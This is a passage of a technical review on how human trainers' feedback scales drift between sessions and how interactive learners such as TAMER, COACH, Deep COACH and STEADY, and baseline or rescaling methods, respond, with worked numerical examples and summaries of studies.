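In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot responses, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences were more likely to hold, but even these often changed.

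*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports steadier judgements. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, every new rating was within one point of the old one. However, all of the ratings could have drifted upwards by one point, a quarter of the scale's range, and still been within this limit. Similarity may also be easier to judge consistently than quality. As in the Tufts study, people agreed less with one another than with their earlier selves. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity.

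*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the writing in research papers, shows the clearest jump between sessions. One of its two annotators labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in a first batch, and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which is the pattern we would expect if each session had its own scale. But this is one person's shift, and the other annotator's rate stayed level after the first fifth of the work. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have made the annotator more alert to annoying prose.

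A change of annotators can shift the scale of feedback even if each annotator is consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two datasets of human judgements used in RLHF research. Leaving out the least consistent annotators moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The study did not compare annotators from successive rounds, so its results show how much the choice of annotators can matter but not how much it usually does.

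Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that annotators may understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the ratings would not reveal the difference. The researchers expect judgements to be more stable when one response is clearly better than the other.

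### Why the numbers change

Fatigue is the simplest explanation for weaker feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues raise it. It cannot explain the virtual-dog result, because all three groups had done the same amount of work. It also fits poorly with the Tufts study, where just over half of the workers became more generous, though tired people might click carelessly in either direction. The decline in feedback to Cobot could come from fatigue, satisfaction or boredom. If users were bored, the learner should respond to the change, because a user who is tired of roll calls wants fewer of them.

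The virtual dog study provides the best evidence for rising standards. People judged the same step more harshly when they had come to expect at least that much from the dog. But no study here had people rate an improving learner on a numeric scale over several days, which is the situation the moving-target conjecture describes. Li and colleagues came closest, but they counted total button presses rather than tracking the strength of praise for a particular kind of move.

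Some trainers taper their praise on purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysis, the study of how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, teaches trainers to do this as a good behaviour becomes established. Their feedback may look the same as that of a trainer whose standards are rising, but a trainer who tapers deliberately can stop if the learner cannot handle it. Nobody has measured how many untrained people taper their praise by choice.

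A change in how people read the scale best explains the Tufts results, because the clips were identical and no learner was improving. It may also explain why one annotator's rate jumped between days. People have to decide what a 6 or "annoying" means, and they may decide differently after seeing more examples or taking a break.

These explanations imply changes in different directions, and the direction matters for a reward-regression learner. If a trainer becomes more generous, the learner predicts more reward for its current behaviour and keeps doing it. Rising standards and deliberate tapering both reduce the praise for whatever the learner now does reliably, while its predictions for actions it has given up stay the same.

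Suppose, for example, that a TAMER learner first takes the roundabout route and earns 24, the median feedback for that route when the virtual dog had previously been bad. It then learns the shortest route, which earns 40 at first but only 20 once the trainer takes it for granted. When the learner's prediction for the shortest route falls below 24, it goes back to the roundabout route. The trainer would probably scold it, since the median for a dog that had been good was −18. With a step size of 0.5, one such scolding lowers the prediction for the roundabout route to 3, and the learner returns to the shortest route.

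## Does treating feedback as an advantage prevent the reversal?

Treating feedback as an advantage prevents the reversal as long as the weaker feedback stays above zero. The learner does not compare praise with a prediction, so weak praise cannot make the action that earned it less likely. But if the zero point shifts between sessions, a good action can still become less likely.

### Why accurate feedback fades

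An action's advantage shrinks as the learner adopts it. Suppose a robot stays with probability P and otherwise rolls forward. Putting its average, V = P × Q(stay) + (1 − P) × Q(roll), into A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) gives

A(stay) = (1 − P) × (Q(stay) − Q(roll))

If each choice is independent of the others, the difference between the two values is constant, so accurate praise for staying shrinks in proportion to 1 − P.

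With a third action, the sign of an action's advantage can change too. Suppose staying is worth 10, turning 5 and rolling forward 2. Turning has an advantage of about +3 while the robot nearly always rolls forward, but about −5 once it nearly always stays. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the general result, which fits their virtual-dog experiment, where people praised a mediocre step after bad behaviour and scolded it after good behaviour.

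### The COACH update

COACH starts from a standard theorem about policies with adjustable parameters θ. If ρ is the long-run reward and d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, then

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ. A learner cannot add up every state and action, but it can use the ones it meets. It meets common actions more often than rare ones, so it divides each contribution by the action's probability. MacGlashan and colleagues then put the trainer's feedback f in place of Q:

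Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The trainer can subtract the same amount from Q for every action in a state without changing the average direction in which feedback moves the policy. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the shared amount cancels. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage, so the same is true of advantage feedback. If the trainer gives feedback equal to the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. However, the trainer cannot see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the learner.

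Suppose the robot keeps a numerical preference for each of its two actions and converts these preferences into probabilities with softmax. It stays with probability 0.8, and the step size is 0.5. For staying, ∇π/π is 0.2 for the staying preference and −0.2 for the rolling preference. Feedback of +1 therefore raises the staying preference by 0.1 and lowers the rolling preference by 0.1.

| Feedback for staying | P(stay) afterwards |
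|---|---|
| +4 | 0.90 |
| +1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.77 |

In COACH, the size of the feedback changes how far the policy moves but not the direction, so MacGlashan and colleagues say that COACH does not have the problem they demonstrated on the TurtleBot. They base this on the update rule and do not describe a trial of COACH in that scenario. COACH did learn all five of their robot behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the two that TAMER failed to learn.

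In the robot version, the size of the feedback also affects which actions get credit. The program keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions whose weight fades at every step, so that one press can reinforce a stretch of behaviour. For presses of +1 and −1, the weight halves about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it halves about every 3.8 minutes, so a +4 at the end of a two-minute session still gives the first action about 70% of full credit. The slow fade was deliberate, to let the trainer reward a whole path at once. But a trainer who switches from the +1 button to the +4 button for the same behaviour will also reinforce whatever the robot did earlier, including its mistakes.

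### The grid-world comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. A simulated learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth +5. The straight path ran through six cells that each cost 1, so the learner had to go around them. A program played the trainer and gave one of three types of feedback:

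| Feedback | What the program sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | +5 at the goal, −1 in a bad cell, otherwise 0 | Q-learning worked, TAMER could fail, and COACH did poorly without a longer trace |
| Action | The same, plus +1 for each correct step | TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning did badly |
| Improvement | The action's advantage under the learner's current policy | COACH did best |

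Each combination of learner and feedback ran 99 times. With improvement feedback, the median TAMER run started very badly but came close to COACH after about ten episodes. However, 29% of the TAMER runs timed out in all 100 episodes. Q-learning still did badly after 100 episodes in 14% of its runs.

The update rule that the paper gives for this experiment cannot produce the reversal, although the 29% looks like evidence of it because advantage feedback shrinks as a learner improves. The rule is the simplified TAMER update, ΔR(s, a) = αf, which only adds up the feedback. Something else therefore caused the failures, unless the program contained a term that the printed formula leaves out.

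One possible cause is that old totals outweighed new feedback. A learner stuck in a loop far from the goal gets feedback close to zero, because no single step changes its prospects much. Feedback this small could take a very long time to outweigh the larger totals from earlier in training. The experiment did not test this explanation.

In the other two rows, COACH also learned well from fixed feedback for correct steps, so it did not need a trainer who gives feedback as advantages. TAMER had only a slight edge with the kind of feedback it was designed for.

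### What the convergence proofs cover

Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy because it ignores the discount factor γ. A learner multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In their example, a learner can go left for a total reward of 14, much of it delayed, or right for an immediate reward of 10. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6.

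According to their analysis, this can happen when the trainer sends the task's immediate reward ("reward feedback") or sends 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other ("policy feedback"). They accept the argument that COACH converges with advantage feedback.

Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and keeps earlier actions at full weight in the trace. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, its average update equals that of REINFORCE, a standard method that also raises the probability of rewarded actions. With advantage feedback, the later terms in the sum average out to zero, so the average update is the same.

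The proof for policy feedback treats the trainer's 1s and 0s as the rewards of a second task and shows that a nearly optimal policy for that task is nearly optimal for the original one. It assumes that a learner following the target policy collects a 1 at every step forever. If the episode ends at the goal, the learner could collect more 1s by stepping back and forth in front of the goal than by reaching it. Q-learning fell into this kind of trap with action feedback in the grid-world comparison.

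The proofs also assume a consistent trainer. They show that E-COACH can learn from several kinds of feedback, but they don't cover a trainer whose scale or zero point changes partway through training.

Shah and colleagues also ran ten copies of each learner on a 10-by-10 grid. TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. Their version of TAMER subtracts its prediction, so the reversal could have contributed, but they report only the average reward per episode, which does not show why a learner failed. They note that TAMER did well with advantage feedback in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. The median run in that experiment did do well, but 29% of the runs failed.

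### Advantages left over from an older policy

Despite these results, Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER should be able to learn from advantages. They say that if it can keep up with the changing feedback, it only has to pick the action with the highest advantage, which is always the optimal action. When choices don't affect one another, this is true as long as the advantages cover every action and come from a single policy. But TAMER's predictions can come from several policies at once.

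The three-action robot shows the difference:

| | Staying | Turning | Rolling forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the trainer | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Advantage while the robot nearly always rolls forward | +8 | +3 | 0 |
| Advantage once it stays 95% of the time and otherwise rolls forward | +0.4 | −4.6 | −7.6 |

Both rows of advantages rank the actions correctly. But suppose TAMER initially learned +8 for staying and +3 for turning, and now mostly stays. It receives +0.4 each time it stays and no feedback for turning. With a step size of 0.5, two such updates lower its prediction for staying from 8 to 4.2 and then to 2.3. The old prediction of 3 for turning is now the highest, so the robot turns.

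Every number the trainer sent was an accurate advantage, and the trainer's preferences never changed. The reversal would probably be brief, because an accurate −4.6 for turning would lower the prediction for turning to −0.8. The reversal also requires an action ranked between the best and the worst. With only two actions, the better one never has a negative advantage and the worse one never has a positive advantage, so mixing old and new feedback cannot reverse their order.

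COACH avoids this problem because it does not store the +3. The +3 made turning more likely when it arrived, and later feedback can make turning less likely again.

### When the program subtracts a baseline

"Advantage" has another common meaning, and using it that way can bring the reversal back. In COACH, a person judges whether an action was better than usual, and the program uses that number directly. In much of reinforcement learning, the program receives an ordinary reward and subtracts a baseline from it, often an estimate of V(s) or, in some language-model training, the average score of a group of responses. The program is then again comparing praise with an expectation, which may come from an earlier session.

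Suppose a trainer has been giving 4 for staying and −1 for rolling forward. The robot stays 80% of the time, so its average reward is 3, and the program uses 3 as its baseline. In the next session, the trainer gives only 1 for staying. The program computes 1 − 3 = −2, so the praise lowers the probability of staying from 0.80 to 0.73.

The correct baseline for the new session would be 0.6. Softmax depends only on the gap between the two preferences, so we can compare the baselines by how much each action changes that gap. A positive change favours staying.

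| Action taken | Probability | Change with baseline 0.6 | Change with stale baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (reward 1) | 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.4 |
| Roll forward (reward −1) | 0.2 | +1.28 | +3.2 |
| Average | | +0.32 | +0.32 |

The averages are equal because the error in the baseline is the same for both actions. Over many small updates, the robot would still learn to stay. But with the stale baseline, four updates in five go in the wrong direction, and a rare large update in the right direction offsets them.

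In a short session, that rare step may not happen. The robot has about a 35% chance of staying three times in a row, which would lower its probability of staying to 0.42. If it then rolls forward and earns −1, the probability rises back to 0.79.

The errors cancel only if the robot picks actions at random according to its policy. A robot that always takes the most probable action would stay three times, after which its probability of staying would fall to 0.42 and it would roll forward. This is the same reversal as in TAMER, though this learner predicts only its average reward.

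They also cancel only if the current policy produced the responses being scored. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which studies language models, shows that the baseline stops being neutral when a model learns from another policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise finds that, in one common formulation with a KL penalty, the baseline cannot be chosen freely at the optimal policy with such data.

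A baseline that adapts quickly limits the unlearning. If the program moves the baseline halfway towards each new reward, it goes from 3 to 2, then 1.5, and so on. Even if the robot stayed every time, its probability of staying would level off at about 0.59, so staying would remain its most probable action.

A baseline can also be too low, for example after a trainer becomes more generous, and almost any action then looks like a success. More generous feedback is harmless for TAMER, which has no baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a high baseline makes the learner "second-guess itself", while a low one makes it commit to whatever it has just done.

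Chung and colleagues tested a learner with two options, worth 1 and 0, and a baseline fixed at −1. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the option worth 0. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that changes the policy more sharply when the learner picks a rare action. Chung and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for ordinary policy gradient, so the percentages don't apply to COACH.

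Baselines are usually said to help by reducing random variation in the updates, but their level can matter even when that variation is the same. Chung and colleagues compared a high and a low baseline that produced equal variation, using options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. All fifteen runs with the high baseline found the best option, while some of the fifteen with the low baseline settled on the 0.7 option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly credits baselines with making updates less aggressive. When a trainer's scale changes, the old baseline therefore risks causing a temporary reversal if it is too high or entrenching a bad habit if it is too low.

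### Why the zero point matters

In COACH, the trainer's own idea of "neutral" serves as the baseline, since the program doesn't have one. Suppose a program collects ratings from 0 to 10 and subtracts 5 to get feedback. A trainer who used to rate staying 6 now rates it 4, though the behaviour is just as good. The feedback changes from +1 to −1, so the probability of staying falls from 0.80 to 0.77 instead of rising to 0.83.

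Most people in the Tufts rating study changed their average rating by more than half a point within half an hour, so ratings near the middle of a scale could easily change sign when treated as advantages. Clear praise is safer because a rating that falls from 10 to 8 still counts as +3, whereas a reward-regression learner could treat the drop as a reason to switch.

If the robot has improved and the trainer now considers its old behaviour substandard, a −1 is accurate and COACH should respond to it. But a −1 can also result from a change in how the trainer interprets the scale, and the program cannot distinguish the two cases.

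*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) addresses feedback with the wrong sign. It adds a filter for mistaken feedback to Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, and starts with a small set of reliable feedback. The learner still learned when up to 40% of the feedback was wrong. A TAMER version learned well with 30% wrong feedback but did much worse with 40%.

The filter may be less useful against a shifted zero point. The experiments did not cover errors that are more common in one direction or for certain kinds of behaviour, and the paper leaves these to future work. A stricter trainer produces such errors by giving negative feedback to all mildly good actions, while feedback on excellent and terrible ones keeps the right sign.

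### Deep COACH removes the magnitude

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduces Deep COACH, which accepts only +1 and −1 as feedback and treats silence as 0. This prevents a trainer from giving weaker praise by accident, but also from showing that one action is much better than another.

Two of the researchers trained Deep COACH in the video game Minecraft to walk to a gold block and, as a separate task, to patrol the edge of a room. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than a hundred feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Weaker praise probably didn't cause this forgetting, since every signal was +1 or −1. Deep COACH also had lapses, which the paper attributes to catastrophic forgetting, but it nearly always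 recovered.

Deep COACH stores and reuses past feedback, which brings back the problem of old advantages. It records how probable each action was when the trainer gave the feedback. When it reuses that feedback, it multiplies the update by the action's current probability divided by the old one. If the probability of turning was 0.3 then and is 0.03 now, the update shrinks to a tenth of its size.

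This corrects for how often the robot now turns, but not for changes in the trainer's opinion of turning. An early +1, given when turning was an improvement, still makes turning more likely after it has become a mistake, though usually by a smaller amount. The program in these experiments never discarded old feedback. It also always took the most probable action, although the theory behind the correction requires random choice, as the paper acknowledges.

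The original COACH struggled in Minecraft for a different reason. It sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. The paper suggests the cause may be the way COACH maps complex images to a few actions, but the basic update could cause this by itself. Once the two-action robot stays with probability 0.999, each scolding of −1 barely changes its preferences. Bringing the probability down to one half takes about a thousand scoldings, whereas a TAMER robot might change its behaviour after one or two.

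The rule that keeps weak praise from eroding a habit can also make the habit hard to undo when the trainer changes their mind. Deep COACH reduces this risk with a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities close to equal. The TurtleBot version of COACH instead changed the preference for the chosen action directly. In the simplest form of that rule, about fourteen scoldings would be enough to undo the habit, but a constant error in the feedback would no longer cancel on average, because it would mostly affect the action the robot takes most often.

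### Comparing behaviour with the best possible

COACH assumes that people compare an action with what the learner usually does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare it with the best the learner could do. This comparison gives the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where the star means that the learner acts optimally from then on. For the three-action robot, it is 0 for staying, −5 for turning and −8 for rolling forward, whatever the robot's current habits. Feedback of this kind would not fade or change sign as the robot improved.

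Knox and colleagues tested the idea on choices between pairs of short recordings, rather than on numeric feedback. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the recording with the higher total reward, but they may instead prefer the one with less regret, which is how far its actions fell short of optimal. For example, one recording might show a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the other a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

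Fifty people made 1,812 such choices about a delivery van in a grid world. The regret model predicted them best, with an average cross-entropy of 0.57 (lower is better), compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The participants had learned the task's rewards beforehand, and the van was not learning from the participants, so the result does not conflict with the virtual-dog experiment. It does not show that numeric praise stays constant as a learner improves.

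If people choose between recordings by total reward, adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change which of two equally long recordings they prefer, so their choices contain no information about which zero point is right. But the added amount can change the best policy. A learner that loses 1 per step will hurry to the goal, while one that gains 1 per step will avoid finishing. Under the regret model, people's choices do contain information about the zero point, because moving it would change which actions are optimal.

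In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by total reward, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A*, and treats it as reward. Picking the action with the highest value would still work, and adding a constant to every value would make no difference. But a program that adds the values up over time is sensitive to their zero point. If it can gain a positive total by going round in a circle, it will never finish, and if every circle has a negative total, it will head for an exit.

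The two ways of using the numbers led to different performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Knox and colleagues could partly fix the zero point by extending the training examples with zero-reward steps after the end of the task.

They also apply the argument to language models. Developers usually treat each response as a separate choice and don't add up scores over a conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring response then works the same way, with the same code, whether the score is a reward or an optimal advantage. A shift that affects all responses to a prompt equally does not change which one scores highest.

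In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge an action by what they believe the learner can do, rather than by comparing it with optimal behaviour. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a learner trained to prefer it may go over the edge. In an experiment, they changed people's preferences significantly by influencing their beliefs about the learner's abilities. If people come to expect more of a learner as it improves, then even their choices between recordings could change between sessions.

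A learner could record which policy produced the behaviour being judged. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can help when chance also affects the outcome. Without the record, the learner in that paper treats all behaviour as if an optimal policy had produced it, so it attributes the results of a poor policy to bad luck. Labelling each recording with its policy improved performance on simulated robot tasks. For the three-action robot, a similar label would show that the old +3 for turning came from a time when the robot nearly always rolled forward.

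*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work to language models. In that setting, the prompt and response fully determine the text, so a learner cannot confuse the effects of a poor policy with bad luck. But the learner could still be trained on judgements that people made when they expected less of the model.

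## Can feedback be rescaled before the learner uses it?

Rescaling a trainer's feedback before the learner uses it prevents the reversal if only the trainer's scale has changed. But lower numbers can also mean the robot has got worse or the trainer has changed their mind. Every way of rescaling assumes one of these explanations, and a wrong assumption can cause a reversal that the raw numbers would not have caused.

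### Keeping only the sign

The simplest method turns all praise into +1 and all scolding into −1. A TAMER robot then predicts 1 for staying whether the trainer sends 10 or 1, so weaker praise cannot lower the prediction. But if the trainer gives rolling forward only a 2, the robot predicts 1 for that too, and its predictions don't favor staying.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each sign as a vote on whether an action is the right one. Their method, Advise, assumes that each vote is correct with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" votes than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right, going by its own votes alone, is

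C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 98.5%. One more piece of praise, however faint, raises it to 99.6%.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. Unlike Advise, the rival methods needed someone to set how much reward to give for a "right" vote, and one of them worked best with 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger. When the teacher always voted and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and the best rival scored 0.58, on a scale where 0 is a learner without human feedback and 1 is the maximum. When the teacher voted half the time and was right 80% of the time, a rival scored highest in Pac-Man and Advise scored highest in Frogger.

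Advise treats wrong votes as random errors, but a trainer who has become stricter misjudges every mildly good action in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates each trainer's C during training, but only as an average over all states. The paper suggests estimating C separately for groups of states, which could reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in some of them.

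Video games also show that a learner can lose useful information when reward magnitudes are removed. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known program that limited every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, this made eating a ghost worth no more than eating a pellet, and the program did not seek out ghosts. A version that received the full rewards learned to hunt them. In Time Pilot, however, the program with limited rewards scored higher.

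### Subtracting a midpoint or a recent average

A scale from 0 to 10 has no negative numbers, so a program might subtract 5 from every rating to make bad actions score below zero. Without the subtraction, a robot whose predictions start at zero may stick with the first action it tries, since even a poor rating is higher than the zero it predicts for untried actions. This is probably why Yu and colleagues, in the Tufts study, say that TAMER performs poorly without a negative range. But the subtraction doesn't prevent the reversal in TAMER. If praise falls from 10 to 1, the error is −9, and it is still −9 after the program subtracts 5 from both the rating and the prediction.

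A sliding window adjusts the midpoint to the trainer's recent ratings instead of fixing it in advance. Yu and colleagues tried a version that compares each rating with the mean of a window of 20 ratings and counts it as positive if it is above the mean and negative otherwise. This works badly for a robot that has finished learning. If the robot behaves correctly every time and always earns an 8, every rating equals the mean and counts as negative. If the trainer's ratings then slip to 6, those count as negative too.

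### Standardising each session

Standardising subtracts the session's mean from each rating and divides the result by the session's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a trainer gives 10 for staying and 2 for rolling forward, equally often, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so the ratings become +1 and −1. If the trainer divides every rating by ten in the next session, standardising removes the change of scale and again gives +1 and −1.

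This depends on the robot behaving about equally well in both sessions. Take a trainer who always rates staying 10, turning 5 and rolling forward 2. In the second session, a programmer makes the robot explore its worse options:

| Session | Action | Share of the session | Trainer's rating | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stay | 1/2 | 10 | +1 |
| First | Turn | 1/2 | 5 | −1 |
| Second | Turn | 1/5 | 5 | +2 |
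| Second | Roll forward | 4/5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The low ratings in the second session were correct, but standardising them gives turning a high rating because it was the robot's best action in that session. If TAMER starts the second session predicting +1 for staying and −1 for turning, and its step size is 0.5, two turns raise the prediction for turning to 0.5 and then to 1.25. When exploration ends, the robot turns instead of staying. The raw ratings would have kept the actions in the right order, with staying above turning.

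Standardising can also fail when the trainer's standards have risen. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any signal defined relative to a learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. The trainer is then in effect subtracting V(s), the learner's usual performance, which differs from state to state. A robot may improve near the ball well before it improves near the cylinder, so no single correction for the whole session will work for both areas.

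### Telling the two cases apart

The program needs something that stays the same between sessions. It could show the trainer a few recorded clips, called anchor items, in every session. Here is how it might interpret the results if the trainer first rated three clips 9, 6 and 3:

| Ratings of the same clips later | Likely explanation | What to do with the new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 3 | The trainer's scale is unchanged | Use them as they are |
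| 6, 4, 2 | The trainer now uses smaller numbers | Multiply them by 1.5 |
| 3, 6, 9 | The trainer wants something different | Let the learner change its behaviour |

Three clips would not be enough in practice. The Tufts workers' repeat ratings scattered around their first ones by roughly two points. With that much scatter, the average shift measured from ten anchors is uncertain by about 0.6 points, and reliably detecting a half-point shift takes about sixty anchors. The Tufts study's hundred repeated clips were in effect anchors, but Yu and colleagues used them to measure the shift, not to correct for it. The program should also mix the anchors in unannounced, because a trainer who recognises an old clip may judge it by the old standard.

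*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) focuses on teaching the trainer instead. Before they teach, people practise on a training task with a display that shows the ideal reward for comparison, so that they learn the scale. This could make different trainers' rewards more alike, but a trainer's standards could still rise later.

### How STEADY works

Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), tries to infer what a person's numbers mean from the numbers alone. It assumes that they come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour the person dislikes. It works as follows:

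1. Collect 20 ratings. Put those above their average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. When a new rating arrives, try it in each group and keep it where it makes the two groups more different.
3. Give the rating a weight, called a confidence score, that depends on where it falls within its group.
4. If the rating is within three standard deviations of the centre of both groups, reduce the overlap by moving the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group. A rating that has only just arrived does not move.
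5. Send the learner the weight, with a plus or minus sign according to the group.

STEADY measures the difference between the groups by their Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move the numbers in one group to turn it into the other. To turn {3, 4} into {8, 9}, we move each number up by 5, so the distance is 5. Adding a new rating of 7 changes the distance to 4.5 if it joins the higher group and 3.83 if it joins the lower group. STEADY counts the 7 as positive because that keeps the groups farther apart.

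The weight is above 1 for a rating on the side of its group's mean away from the other group, and at most 1 for a rating on the side nearer the other group. Oddly, among ratings on the nearer side, the printed formula gives the lowest weight to those closest to their own group's mean and almost full weight to those closest to the other group's mean. In a symmetrical group, praise just above the mean would count about three times as much as praise just below it. STEADY's output therefore still varies in size, which could mislead a TAMER learner if two actions both earn praise.

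### The test of STEADY

Yu and colleagues trained TAMER models to press the button, using the ratings from their crowdworkers. Each model learned from one worker's feedback, with 45 models in each condition, and ran ten times on the real robot. A run could earn between −50 and 14 points, of which a successful press was worth 10. Models trained with STEADY had a higher average return than every alternative that used human feedback:

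| Feedback without STEADY | STEADY's lead in average return |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" labels | 4.22 |
| Numeric ratings with 5 subtracted | 5.12 |
| Numeric ratings split into positive and negative at 5 | 4.99 |
| Numeric ratings split by a sliding window | 6.07 |

The last three comparisons are the least confounded, because they use the same people's ratings as STEADY. The sliding window did worst, even though Yu and colleagues chose its length after trying windows of 1 to 200 ratings.

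The experiment tested noisy ratings from a single sitting, without a deliberate drop in the scale between sessions. STEADY's rules suggest that it would handle a small drop better than a large one. When the positive and negative ratings don't overlap, the line dividing them lies closer to the mean of the smaller group. If a robot has received 90 positive ratings averaging 8.5 and 10 negative ones averaging 3.5, anything above about 4 still counts as praise.

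But suppose a trainer gives 50 ratings near 8 and 50 near 4, and then halves every later rating. The dividing line is at 6, so good behaviour, which now earns 4, counts as bad. The negative group grows with each new rating, and the line moves up towards 8. Step 4 would help only if the groups were wide enough to overlap. Restarting STEADY with each session would avoid this, but some ratings from a session of uniformly bad behaviour would still be placed in the positive group, as they are with standardising.

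### Using ratings only for comparison

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) deal with drift by comparing only ratings that a person gave within a few seconds of each other. They used recorded feedback from 50 people who had each trained agents in three video games for five or ten minutes. People often gave near-identical behaviour very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen take this as evidence that people's standards shift, though random variation could produce the same pattern.

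Their program turns ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, into 45 pairs. In each pair, it marks the behaviour with the higher rating as preferred, or records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then trains a reward model on the pairs, and the agent continues learning from that model after the person has left.

Among the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, this method beat a model trained directly on the ratings in all three games. Among all 50 people, it did slightly worse than that model in one game, Find Treasure. A second version, which combined the outputs of all 50 people's reward models, did best in all three games. Removing either the short windows or the ties hurt performance.

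Short windows also avoid the mistake in the standardising example. The first session would show that staying is better than turning, and the second that turning is better than rolling forward. Neither comparison would suggest that turning is better than staying.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, instead use the order of rating categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their program, R4, picks one recording from each category, ranks them by predicted total reward, and adjusts its predictions until the ranks match the person's. The distance between categories doesn't matter. The categories can also change during training to allow for people adjusting their standards. R4 starts with several grades of bad behaviour and merges them once the learner improves.

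R4's theoretical guarantees assume that the trainer sorts behaviour without error according to one fixed reward. If the trainer rates the same recording "good" on Monday and "neutral" on Tuesday, the program has to rank it above itself. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the earlier method that R4 builds on. That method sets the boundaries between categories so that each category contains as many recordings as the trainer put there. The boundary for "good" rises if the trainer becomes stricter, but also if a batch has fewer good recordings.

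A program can also model why a trainer gives a particular response. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) makes the probabilities of praise, scolding and silence depend on the action's advantage. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work that assumes trainers praise a correct action at first and then taper off. A learner that assumes this can treat fading praise as a sign of success, but it could misread a trainer who stops praising an action because they no longer want it.

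### Rescaling inside the learner

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, standardises the numbers that a neural network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and spread σ, and the network predicts standardised values, which the program converts back with

prediction = σ × (network output) + μ

Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that the converted predictions stay exactly the same. If that layer has weights w and a constant b, their new values are

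w_new = (σ / σ_new) × w

b_new = (σ × b + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

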